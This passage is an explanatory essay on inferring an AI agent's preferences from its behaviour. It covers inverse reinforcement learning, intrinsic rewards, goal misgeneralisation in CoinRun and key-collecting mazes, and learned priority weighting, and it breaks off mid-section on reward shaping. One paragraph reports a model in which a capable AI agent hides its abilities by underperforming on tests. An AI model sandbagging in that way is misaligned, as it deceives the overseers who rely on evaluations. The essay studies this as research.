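# Learning an AI system's intrinsic preferences from its behaviour, and what this means for alignment in driving and robotics

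## Task rewards, preferences, and three meanings of "intrinsic"

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person or machine favours from how they behave. In artificial intelligence, engineers want to use it to build machines that pick up what people want beyond the instructions they give, and to find out what a trained machine favours beyond the score it was trained on. A preference here means a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and does not imply feeling or consciousness. The hardest part is identifying when a thing is preferred as an end, because the choice can look the same when the thing is only a means.

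Suppose that designers reward a driverless car for parking quickly. It loses one point for every second and gains 100 points once it is in a bay. It can reach the nearer of two free bays in 10 seconds, but would then box in the car next to it. The far bay takes 25 seconds to reach, and parking there blocks nobody. The near bay is worth 90 points and the far bay 75, so a car that maximises the score takes the near one. The passenger might well have picked the far one, perhaps because she cares about the neighbour, or perhaps only because she wants to keep her doors free of scratches. If the car itself takes the far bay, the score does not explain why, so the car's training must have given it some leaning that is not part of the score.

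Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the boxed-in neighbour to show how a reward that is easy to write down can miss what people regard as good driving. A reward can also favour something that nobody wants. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that struggled to learn parallel parking with a reward that had worked for perpendicular and diagonal bays. The researchers first suspected too little training or poor settings, but then found that the reward favoured one heading. An agent facing the other way along the bay had to turn through 180 degrees to earn the full reward, although the two positions are equally good parking. The agent learned the task after they rewrote the reward to treat both headings alike and tuned the training again.

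### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning any system that acts, by giving it numerical scores for what it does. The notation below is close to that of *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023).

- The state $s$ is the situation at one moment: where the car is, how fast it is moving, which bays are free.
- An action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking.
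- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action, written as the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.
- A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives each state or action a number. The task reward is the one that designers give an agent for doing a particular task.
- The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\mid s_0=s\right]$, is the total future reward the agent can expect from there if it follows policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

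A state's reward often differs from its value. One second before the car is in the bay, its reward is −1, as at any other moment of driving, but the value of that state is 99 if later points count in full. An observer who sees the car head for that spot could easily conclude that the spot itself is its goal.

A reward function can also describe somebody's preferences, even if nobody has written the function down. If the passenger would give up 20 points' worth of speed to avoid boxing someone in, a function with an entry of −20 for boxing someone in describes her choices. Amin and colleagues write the person's full reward as $Y=\theta_\star+R$, where $R$ is the task reward and $\theta_\star$ is everything she brings to the task herself. Including the −20 lowers the near bay's score to 70 points, so she prefers the far bay, which scores 75.

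### An end, a constant, or a signal from inside

Amin and colleagues call $\theta_\star$ "intrinsic", and much of the confusion in this literature starts with that word.

In philosophy, "intrinsic" describes what is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains this by asking why helping people is good. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, which is good because it pleases them, and the chain must eventually reach something that is simply good. The distinction between ends and means also applies to preferences, but calling a preference intrinsic doesn't imply that its object is good, since a person can want something worthless for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant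 watches. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook them more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

Amin and colleagues call the preferences $\theta_\star$ "intrinsic" because they stay constant while the task reward $R$ changes from one task to the next. Their example is a person who gets coffee, drives to work and talks to co-workers, with the same concern in each task for health, financial well-being and staying within moral and legal limits.

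In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" can also describe a reward that arises inside the agent. Barto and Şimşek (2005), in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use the word in three senses within two pages. They begin with the psychologists' definition, doing something because it is inherently enjoyable. They then observe that an animal's reward signals come from its own brain, even when the cause is a pat on the head, so in this sense all reward is intrinsic. Because the word then no longer distinguishes some rewards from others, they redefine an intrinsic reward as one designed to help with a wide class of problems instead of a particular one. Later work mostly keeps the second sense, a reward that arises inside the agent. In the review by Latyshev and Panov, the agent computes an extra reward from its own model of the world, for instance from the error in its prediction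 of the next state. In one common design, it adds this reward to the task reward.

A preference can easily fit one meaning of "intrinsic" but not another. Financial well-being is on Amin and colleagues' list of constants, but money is a standard example of a means. A passenger who asks for the coast road on one day of her holiday may want the view for its own sake, but have no such wish on Monday's commute. Her preference is then for an end, but it isn't constant. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts a student who does his mathematics homework out of interest with a classmate who does it for the grade. Both motives are inside the students' heads, but the classmate wants the grade as a means.

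The same is true of machines in Barto and Şimşek's own experiment. Their agent explored a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell and a toy monkey, and earned extra reward in proportion to its error in predicting events such as a change of light. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to something else. This reward came from inside the agent, but it was temporary, and the designers had added it to speed up learning.

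Separate names keep the three meanings of "intrinsic" distinct. An *intrinsic preference* is a preference for something as an end, while an *instrumental preference* is a preference for something as a means. A *cross-task preference* stays the same from task to task, whether it is intrinsic or instrumental. An *intrinsic reward signal* is a reward that the agent computes for itself in addition to the task reward. Training with such a signal may well give the agent preferences, but that causal claim needs evidence beyond the shared word "intrinsic".

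### Who observes whom

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. Under this definition, either the observer or the observed agent can be a machine. In the survey's running example, a self-driving car has to merge into heavy traffic and models the behaviour of a car already on the freeway. The problem is the same whether a person or a program is driving that other car.

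In most of the early work, the AI system observes a person. In Amin and colleagues' setting, the agent proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates her own whenever the proposal falls too far short of what she would have done. More recent work often reverses the roles. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for parties with private information. Here the AI system has the private information, since the people who deploy it know neither its preferences nor the full range of what it can do.

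An observer infers preferences from choices in the same way whether the chooser is a person or an AI system. The observer has a record of choices, a picture of the available options, and an assumption about how preferences turn into choices, and looks for a reward function under which those choices make sense. Suppose the passenger takes the wheel and drives to the far bay. If she is maximising her total, she must assign boxing in a neighbour a penalty of at least 15 points, the difference between 90 and 75. If a safety inspector sees the driverless car go to the far bay unprompted, the same reasoning gives the same minimum penalty for the car. In neither case can the observer tell whether the penalty is 16 or 60, whether it reflects concern for neighbours or for paintwork, or whether the choice would be the same tomorrow at the supermarket.

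The two directions differ in access and candour. Researchers can test software in thousands of invented car parks in an afternoon, but no passenger would put up with that. The person in Amin and colleagues' setting cooperates because she wants the agent to learn, whereas Bergemann and colleagues have to allow for an AI agent that conceals things. In their model, a capable agent can pass for a less capable one by underperforming on a test, but a weak agent cannot fake abilities it lacks. A method that works well on a helpful passenger may therefore fail on a system that benefits from being misread.

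### What it means to say that a machine prefers something

In "The car prefers the far bay", "prefers" is a word we normally use for people. Bergemann and colleagues describe how such language can be taken literally, metaphorically or normatively.

On a literal reading, a system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a similar theory, due to Timothy Schroeder, on which to desire a thing is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Bergemann and colleagues themselves raise a practical difficulty. Developers first reward a language model for predicting text and then modify those rewards in complicated ways, so nobody can simply read the resulting preferences off the training. Schroeder's theory also seems to fit trained machines rather badly, because a car that stopped learning at the factory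 no longer uses representations to drive learning but still chooses parking bays.

The metaphorical reading treats a preference as shorthand for a stable pattern of choice. Economists have long described consumers this way, without claiming anything about what goes on in their heads. The normative reading treats consistent preferences as a standard that capable systems should come to meet, at least where they compete in markets. An agent that will pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A again can be made to repeat the cycle indefinitely, losing money each time. This is a reason to expect consistency from future systems, but it isn't evidence of what any particular system prefers.

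The definition of a preference as a disposition to choose is closest to the metaphorical reading, but it goes beyond summarising past choices because a disposition also covers situations that have not come up yet. Philosophers call this the action-based theory of desire, which according to the encyclopedia is the most widely held. Its critics object that it counts tics as desires, since someone who stutters is disposed to stutter but does not want to. Similarly, a car with badly aligned wheels is disposed to drift left. The usual fix is to say that an agent desires a result only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that result about. This suggests testing whether the car reaches the same outcome by another route when its usual one is blocked. Bad wheel alignment alone would not make it do so.

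*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical criterion for when a system's behaviour justifies attributing goals and beliefs to it. In the paper's setup, a theorist studies a robot that somebody else built, for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist knows the robot's complete policy, which specifies how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. She then looks for an imaginary environment, with a success signal, in which this policy makes success as likely as possible. The environment represents what the robot "believes" about its surroundings, and the success signal represents what it is "trying" to do. If the policy is optimal in that environment, the theorist may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the robot.

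However, some such attribution always exists. If the robot succeeds whatever it does, every policy is optimal. For any deterministic policy, there is also an environment in which only that policy is optimal, because any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. There are usually many other permissible attributions, and they can be very different. So the mere fact that a goal fits a system's behaviour does not distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues include thermostats because they want to explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

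They also acknowledge that their account lacks a way to rank the attributions. A criterion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" inspired the work, would help. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports it, we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system only where this explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A useful attribution therefore has to make predictions that could be wrong. The forfeit-everything reading fails this test badly because it only repeats the parking manoeuvres it was built from, whereas "the car avoids boxing others in" predicts what the car will do in the next car park.

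Even with a good criterion, a second problem remains. McGregor and colleagues point out that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs, and that inferring those beliefs requires some knowledge of what the chooser values. The driverless car may have gone to the far bay because its cameras wrongly registered the near one as occupied. Work on IRL generally avoids this problem by assuming that the observer knows the environment, and often that the agent does too.

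### Whether there is anything to recover

A sceptic can still object that a trained network has no intrinsic preferences to find. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses a version of this objection, which holds that an AI system's outputs need not reflect any stable internal state that could count as a belief. The same doubt extends to desires. In reply, the paper cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that beliefs could well be useful for predicting text, so whether language models have them is "largely an empirical matter". This seems right, but it only leaves open the possibility that these models have beliefs or desires.

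Bergemann and colleagues offer a less demanding reply. An auctioneer can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how bidders' brains produce their bids, and people can likewise study an AI system's choices and the incentives that shift them. This answers sceptics who doubt that there are inner states, but not those who doubt that the choices are stable. That second doubt is serious, because Bergemann and colleagues themselves accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, the text a user gives a language model, and suggest reading their results as conditional on it. An observer can check stability without deciding whether machines have minds. If the car takes the far bay when the tarmac is grey and the near bay when it is green, with the neighbour boxed in just the same, it has no settled disposition about neighbours.

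## How a trained agent comes to favour things its task reward does not name

If the driverless car keeps choosing the far bay whatever the colour of the tarmac, something in its training must have produced that tendency. Its designers may have added a second reward to the one for parking quickly. The car may have picked up the habit by accident, because the bays that blocked nobody happened to score highly in the car parks where it trained. Or it may have learned to weigh its objectives differently in different situations because this served some broader goal. Researchers have produced each of these effects in small simulated worlds, where they can trace a tendency to its cause.

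### A reward added on purpose

Designers usually add a second reward because the first comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player moves between rooms and scores only by finding objects or reaching the exit. An agent that tries actions at random almost never gets that far. The usual remedy is to pay it for exploring as well:

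$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{int}}+\beta\,r_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the task reward, $r_{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. A simple novelty signal is $r_{\text{int}}(s)=1/N(s)$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. Curiosity usually means a reward for prediction error, as in Barto and Şimşek's playroom.

Suppose the car has parked in the near bay thousands of times and never in the far one, and that $\alpha$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 1. On the first visit, the far bay is worth 75 + 20 = 95 points, against 90 for the near bay, so the car takes the far one. On the second visit, the bonus has dropped to 10 and the far bay is worth 85, so the car returns to the near bay and boxes in its neighbour. An inspector who saw only the first visit could mistake novelty-seeking for consideration towards the neighbour. Aubret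 and colleagues point out that because such a signal keeps changing, the agent generally can't settle on one policy that stays best.

An intrinsic reward can also draw an agent to useless things. Agents rewarded for prediction error stand and watch random noise in a 3D environment because they can never predict it. One remedy, the intrinsic curiosity module, trains the agent to work out which action led from one state to the next. The agent's internal picture of its surroundings then keeps mainly what its actions affect and leaves out the noise. With this module, an agent crossed 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any task reward.

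The curiosity module still has trouble with the game *Kaboom*, where the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies. According to *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), the flashing earns the agent a high curiosity reward for failing. Filtering out uncontrollable noise presumably doesn't help, because the agent's own mistakes trigger the flashes. The paper's method for balancing the curiosity and task rewards reduced the damage in such games. In *Enduro*, where the two rewards conflict more sharply, the method could not fully remove the effects of curiosity, and the agent played poorly. So the curiosity reward can change an agent's behaviour in ways that make it worse at its task, even though the designers meant the reward only as a training aid.

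A reward that differs from the designer's goal isn't always a mistake, though. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg argued in 2010 that the best reward to give an agent can be different from the one by which the designer judges it. The argument depends on the agent's limits. With unlimited experience and computing power, an agent could simply maximise the designer's reward. A real agent has a finite training life, and a reward that steers it towards useful discoveries may leave it with more of the designer's points than the designer's own reward would. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) treats this as an optimisation problem, which one can write as

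$$\eta^{*}=\arg\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\left[G^{\text{life}}\right]$$

where $\eta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the intrinsic reward, $\mathcal{T}$ is a task drawn from some range of tasks, and $G^{\text{life}}$ is all the task reward that the agent collects during its training life. Counting a whole life instead of a single episode matters because the agent can then afford to explore early on and profit later.

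*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) turns the idea into an algorithm that changes the policy to earn more of the two rewards combined, while changing the intrinsic reward so that the resulting policy earns more of the task reward alone. The agent comes to favour things the designer never asked for, because favouring them helps it earn more task reward. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) credits the 2010 framework with showing that intuition alone is sometimes a poor guide to a good reward. Its own method constrains the learned reward more tightly, by minimising the distance between what the intrinsic reward and the task reward push the agent to do.

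Each of these rewards is best only for the tasks and training lifetime the designer had in mind. Outside those conditions, an agent keeps its preferences, but they may no longer help it.

### A goal that coincided with the reward

An agent can also acquire a substitute goal that nobody gave it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with human evolution, which selected for descendants and produced people who mostly care more about things like food and love. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new environment stays competent but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the task reward. For example, a car might drive smoothly to the wrong place. This is probably more dangerous than a lack of skill that makes a car crash in an unfamiliar car park, since the car can use all its skill to reach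 the wrong place.

The definition of goal misgeneralisation has to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. In the first, the agent pursues some reward function $R$, and the probability of the path is $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, an average over reward functions weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. In the second, the agent is a device following some policy, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is a similar average over policies. Goal misgeneralisation requires low task reward together with $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. This is close to a numerical form of Dennett's criterion that a goal must explain the behaviour better than a mechanical description does. The researchers calculated these quantities only in a small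 grid world. In their larger experiments, they watched the agent and proposed a goal that fitted its behaviour.

The best-known of those experiments uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it and competently made its way to the end of the level. Moving right and getting the coin had led to the same reward in training, and moving right appears to be easier to learn. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall beside the coin.

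The agent still picks up many coins by chance, which makes its indifference hard to measure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this 3.63-point difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that their agent missed the coin a little less often than one for which the coin was invisible, so the coin may have attracted their agent slightly.

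More varied training mostly fixes the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a separate replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

Rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the coin lies somewhere unusual in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right then loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training for the highest average score does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that a policy with the wrong goal can still be approximately optimal if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. Minimax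 regret training instead aims to keep the agent's worst regret small. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned in a level and the most it could have earned there, so a missed coin counts in full however rare its position. The paper proves that approximately achieving this objective protects against goal misgeneralisation, but the training must still be able to draw on levels that separate the two goals.

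In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest. They rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed its reward. Its preference for keys began as instrumental, but in the test mazes it no longer depended on whether the keys were useful. Somebody who saw only those mazes might well conclude that the agent valued keys as an end.

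These studies showed that agents can acquire the wrong goal, but gave little help in predicting which one. Brown and Young (2026) take up that question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another object as the goal. Afterwards, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

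These agents never had to choose between two goals during training, so their choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving every object a score and assuming that an agent picks A over B with probability $\sigma(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference to a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. This is good evidence that trained agents have stable dispositions, at least in these mazes.

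The order of training also mattered, and reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. After the second stage, the agent was still drawn to features of the first goal, even if the second goal didn't share them. If both goals were red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger, and its preference for the new shape was weaker than it would otherwise have been.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It uses a few numbers to describe what attracts an agent, and simulates how each stage of training would change them. The model predicted preferences well, including for types of training that it had not been fitted to. But even among simple mazes, there doesn't seem to be one rule about which feature an agent will come to prefer. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, while an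 agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find yellow diagonal lines chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

### Priorities learned in the service of another goal

So far each agent has had a leaning towards some particular thing. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, study an agent that changes its priorities as its situation changes. They call these priorities "emotional preferences", but mean only a learned, situation-dependent weighting of objectives, and make no claim about feelings. Their agent has two parts:

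1. An inner controller learns to pursue two objectives, achievement and energy, under any weighting $\mathbf{w}=(w_{\text{ach}},w_{\text{en}})$ of two non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With $(1,0)$ it cares only about achievement, and with $(0,1)$ only about energy.
2. The researchers freeze this controller, so that it learns nothing further.
3. An outer network reads the current state $s_t$ and produces a weighting $\mathbf{w}_t$. The inner controller then takes the action with the highest weighted value, $a_t=\arg\max_a \mathbf{w}_t^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s_t,a,\mathbf{w}_t)$, where $\mathbf{Q}$ lists the future achievement and future energy it expects from each action.
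4. The outer network earns one point for every step the agent survives and nothing for fruit or batteries. By trial and error, it learns which weighting prolongs survival in which state.

The agent lives on a three-by-three grid. One square has a tree with one to four fruits, and another has a box with one to three batteries. The agent starts with six units of energy, and each action uses one. Collecting fruit counts as achievement but supplies no energy, while a battery restores the agent's energy to full. The game ends when the energy runs out or the agent asks for help.

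Liu and colleagues compared the learned weighting with several alternatives over 200,000 episodes. The figures below are averages per episode, with the spread also given for survival.

| Agent | Steps survived | Fruits | Calls for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weighting | 14.97 ± 4.18 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Direct training on survival | 16.00 ± 4.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Hand-written rule: energy while batteries remain, then achievement | 14.53 ± 4.11 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
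| Best fixed weighting (half and half) | 12.88 ± 4.34 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

The learned weighting clearly beats any fixed one. It beats the hand-written rule by less than half a step. Over so many episodes that is too large to be luck, but it is a small gain for an extra network. The network seems to have learned something similar to the rule by itself. In a sample of 1,000 episodes, its weighting came closest to pure achievement in 2,760 states, and in 93.3% of these no battery was left.

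The agent trained directly on survival collects hardly any fruit, so it's odd that the other agent collects so much. Liu and colleagues see this as a richer organisation of behaviour, but there is also a more mundane explanation. When energy is weighted heavily, the inner controller tends to ask for help once it has used the batteries, which ends the game. Switching to achievement probably keeps the agent alive a little longer by sending it after fruit instead. Fruit collection also fell while the outer network was training, which suggests that survival training allowed fruit collection to continue more than it reinforced it.

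The outer network can only choose among behaviours the inner controller already has, and the researchers attribute the shortfall of about one step to this restriction. They prove that the shortfall disappears if the inner behaviours can reproduce the best action in every state. Otherwise, their upper bound on the loss multiplies any mismatch by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at the discount factor they used, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless the match is almost perfect.

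A second environment was a four-by-four grid with a danger zone and a third objective, safety. There the agent sometimes put nearly all the weight on energy when no batteries were left to collect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the inner controller's training. With energy weighted heavily, the controller usually asked for help after using up the batteries, so it had little training in some low-energy states that came later. Its actions in those states could happen to prolong survival, and the outer network learned to exploit them.

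This makes it hard to call the priority either an end or a means. Judged by its history, it is a means, since the outer network learned to favour energy only where that lengthened the agent's life. But the trained network maps states to weightings without checking whether energy will help, so if the batteries stopped working, it would go on favouring energy until somebody retrained it. The preference for keys in the mazes has the same history. To find out what such an agent would give up energy for, an observer has to change the circumstances and watch what it does. When no battery is left, it isn't clear that the agent has a preference for energy at all, because the weighting is an instruction to the inner controller, which in an unfamiliar state may do something quite different from seeking energy.

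For the same reason, one safeguard that Liu and colleagues suggest is less secure than it looks. They propose a minimum weight for safety so that the outer network can never ignore it completely, but a high weight guarantees careful behaviour only where the inner controller has learned what careful behaviour is. The results already give some cause for concern, because the agent with learned weightings spent 0.61 steps per episode in the danger zone, compared with 0.44 for the agent trained directly on survival. The researchers point out that batteries can lie inside the zone, so entering it may be worth the risk, but the directly trained agent collected slightly more batteries while taking less risk.

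These results come from synthetic worlds with a few squares, six possible actions and every object in view. The designers named the objectives in advance, so the agent learned when to favour energy or fruit but could not learn to favour anything else. Most trained systems have no list of objective weights to inspect. Liu and colleagues claim only that the mechanism is feasible, and leave continuous movement, hidden objects and real-world use as open questions.

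### Robots that set their own goals

Some robots have no fixed list of objectives. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots capable of open-ended learning, which use signals such as novelty, surprise or growing competence to discover new goals and then practise reaching them. The designers choose the signal but not the resulting goals. A household robot might acquire useful skills that nobody thought to ask for, as well as unwanted habits.

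van Lier and colleagues argue that complete alignment with human values is impossible for such robots. They doubt that anybody can build a machine capable of moral reasoning, and add that an autonomous moral machine might not share our values anyway. The alternative is to give the robot a set of values, but then somebody has to have the authority to choose them, conflicts between them need settling, the values will change over time, and engineers may not manage to encode them in full. These are real difficulties, although the first three would arise just as much with a robot that never set a goal of its own. Self-set goals mainly add the problem that designers can't list in advance what the robot will come to favour.

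Van Lier and colleagues therefore give three conditions for accepting the remaining risk. The risk must be limited, which depends on how likely, severe and reversible the harm could be and who is exposed to it. Somebody must be able to justify the risk to the people who bear it. The judgement must also stay open to revision, because a robot's effects on its surroundings may become clear only after it arrives. They want developers to establish what a robot can and cannot do, and experts to match it to a suitable setting. An organisation such as a hospital or museum would then try it out and define the range of behaviour it is allowed to learn, before people use such robots at home.

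The proposal is conceptual and has no experiments. Its gradual approach makes sense for preferences that nobody can predict, but it relies on people learning to anticipate a robot from its body, surroundings and past behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation makes past behaviour a less reliable guide than this approach assumes. For example, a hospital robot might learn to take supplies to the lift because nurses always waited there during its trial, and it would pass every check until the nurses waited somewhere else.

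## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour, and why many fit

To predict what the hospital robot will do once the nurses wait somewhere else, an observer has to know what it was pursuing when it went to the lift. The reward function that IRL infers from the robot's behaviour may still describe its behaviour when circumstances change. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them would lead to opposite actions in new circumstances. More data rules out some of these candidates, but others will still fit no matter how much data is collected.

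### From a record of choices to a reward function

To infer what a driver wants on her way to work, an IRL method needs a record of the turns she takes, a description of the available roads and how long each one takes, and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a chooser gets from a reward function to a policy. According to Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most methods use one of three behavioural models:

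- **Optimality.** The chooser always takes an action with the highest value.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The chooser takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a)}$, where $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking $a$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The number $\beta$ is the chooser's sensitivity. At zero she picks at random, and as it grows she comes closer to optimality.
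- **Maximal causal entropy.** The chooser maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. The formula has the same shape as the Boltzmann one, but the value of an action now allows for the randomness of her later choices.

The earliest methods looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beat its rivals by the widest margin. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, has mostly replaced them. It describes each path $\tau$ by its feature counts $\phi(\tau)$, such as the minutes spent driving and the number of quiet streets used. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of these counts, $\theta^{\top}\phi(\tau)$. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is

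$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^{\top}\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta^{\top}\phi(\tau')}$$

The sum runs over all the paths the driver could have taken, and the weights $\theta$ include her sensitivity. The method is called maximum entropy because this distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same average feature counts, so using it assumes no pattern beyond those averages.

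Fitting means choosing the weights that make the record most probable. If $\bar\phi$ is the average of the observed feature counts, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(\theta)=\theta^{\top}\bar\phi-\log Z(\theta),\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=\bar\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\phi(\tau)]$$

The gradient of $L$ is the observed feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. If the driver uses quiet streets more often than predicted, the method raises the weight on quiet streets, and it repeats such corrections until the two sets of counts agree. Every local maximum of $L$ is also a global maximum, so the procedure doesn't get stuck at weights that fit less well than the best ones. But many different weightings can reach this maximum and so fit the behaviour equally well.

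Instead of watching somebody act, an observer can show her two paths and ask which is better. The usual model of her answers is

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))}}$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the total reward along a path. She makes more mistakes when the two paths are worth nearly the same. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two paths in the sum, and it is also the logistic formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices between objects.

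### A driver who takes the quiet street

A commuter can drive to work along a main road or take a quiet street that costs her 2 more minutes. Over ten trips, she takes the quiet street eight times. Let each minute cost her one point, and let $q$ be what quiet is worth to her in minutes. The quiet route is then better than the main road by $q-2$, so if she is Boltzmann-rational,

$$0.8=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(q-2)}}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q=2+\frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

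With a sensitivity of 1 per minute, quiet is worth 3.39 minutes to her. A method that starts from $q=0$ predicts 1.2 quiet trips in ten, then raises $q$ until the prediction matches the eight in the record.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity. If it is 0.5, her choices are noisier, so she must like quiet more to pick it so consistently, and quiet is worth 4.77 minutes. If it is −1, she tends to take whichever route is worse for her. She then usually takes the quiet street because quiet is worth only 0.61 minutes to her, which doesn't make up for the detour. She may also have no taste for quiet. With a sensitivity of 1, she would then make the same choices if she wrongly believed that the quiet street was 1.39 minutes faster than the main road.

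With only ten trips and a sensitivity of 1, a rough 95% interval for $q$ runs from 1.8 to 4.9 minutes. Observing 1,000 trips in the same proportion would narrow it to between 3.2 and 3.5, but would provide no evidence about whether 1 was the right sensitivity. Changing the detour would provide more, as the last column below shows.

| Assumption about the driver | Worth of quiet, in minutes | Quiet trips predicted if the detour grows to 4 minutes |
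|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 1 | 3.39 | 35% |
| Sensitivity 0.5 | 4.77 | 60% |
| Sensitivity −1 | 0.61 | 97% |
| Sensitivity 1, and misjudges the detour by 3.39 minutes | 0 | 35%, if her error stays the same |

Roadworks on the quiet street would therefore distinguish the three sensitivities, but they wouldn't show whether she prefers quiet or makes a constant error about traffic. To find out, somebody would have to show her the true journey times and see whether she changes her route.

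### What unlimited data leaves open

Even if the observer has the right behavioural model and unlimited data, several reward functions still fit the behaviour. Under the optimality model, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward function trivial if all policies earn the same under it, and note that some trivial functions aren't constant. The Boltzmann model rules out trivial functions for the commuter, since under one she would choose at random and take the quiet street five times in ten.

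Other ambiguities survive the Boltzmann model too. One comes from potential-based shaping, which changes a reward function $r$ into

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

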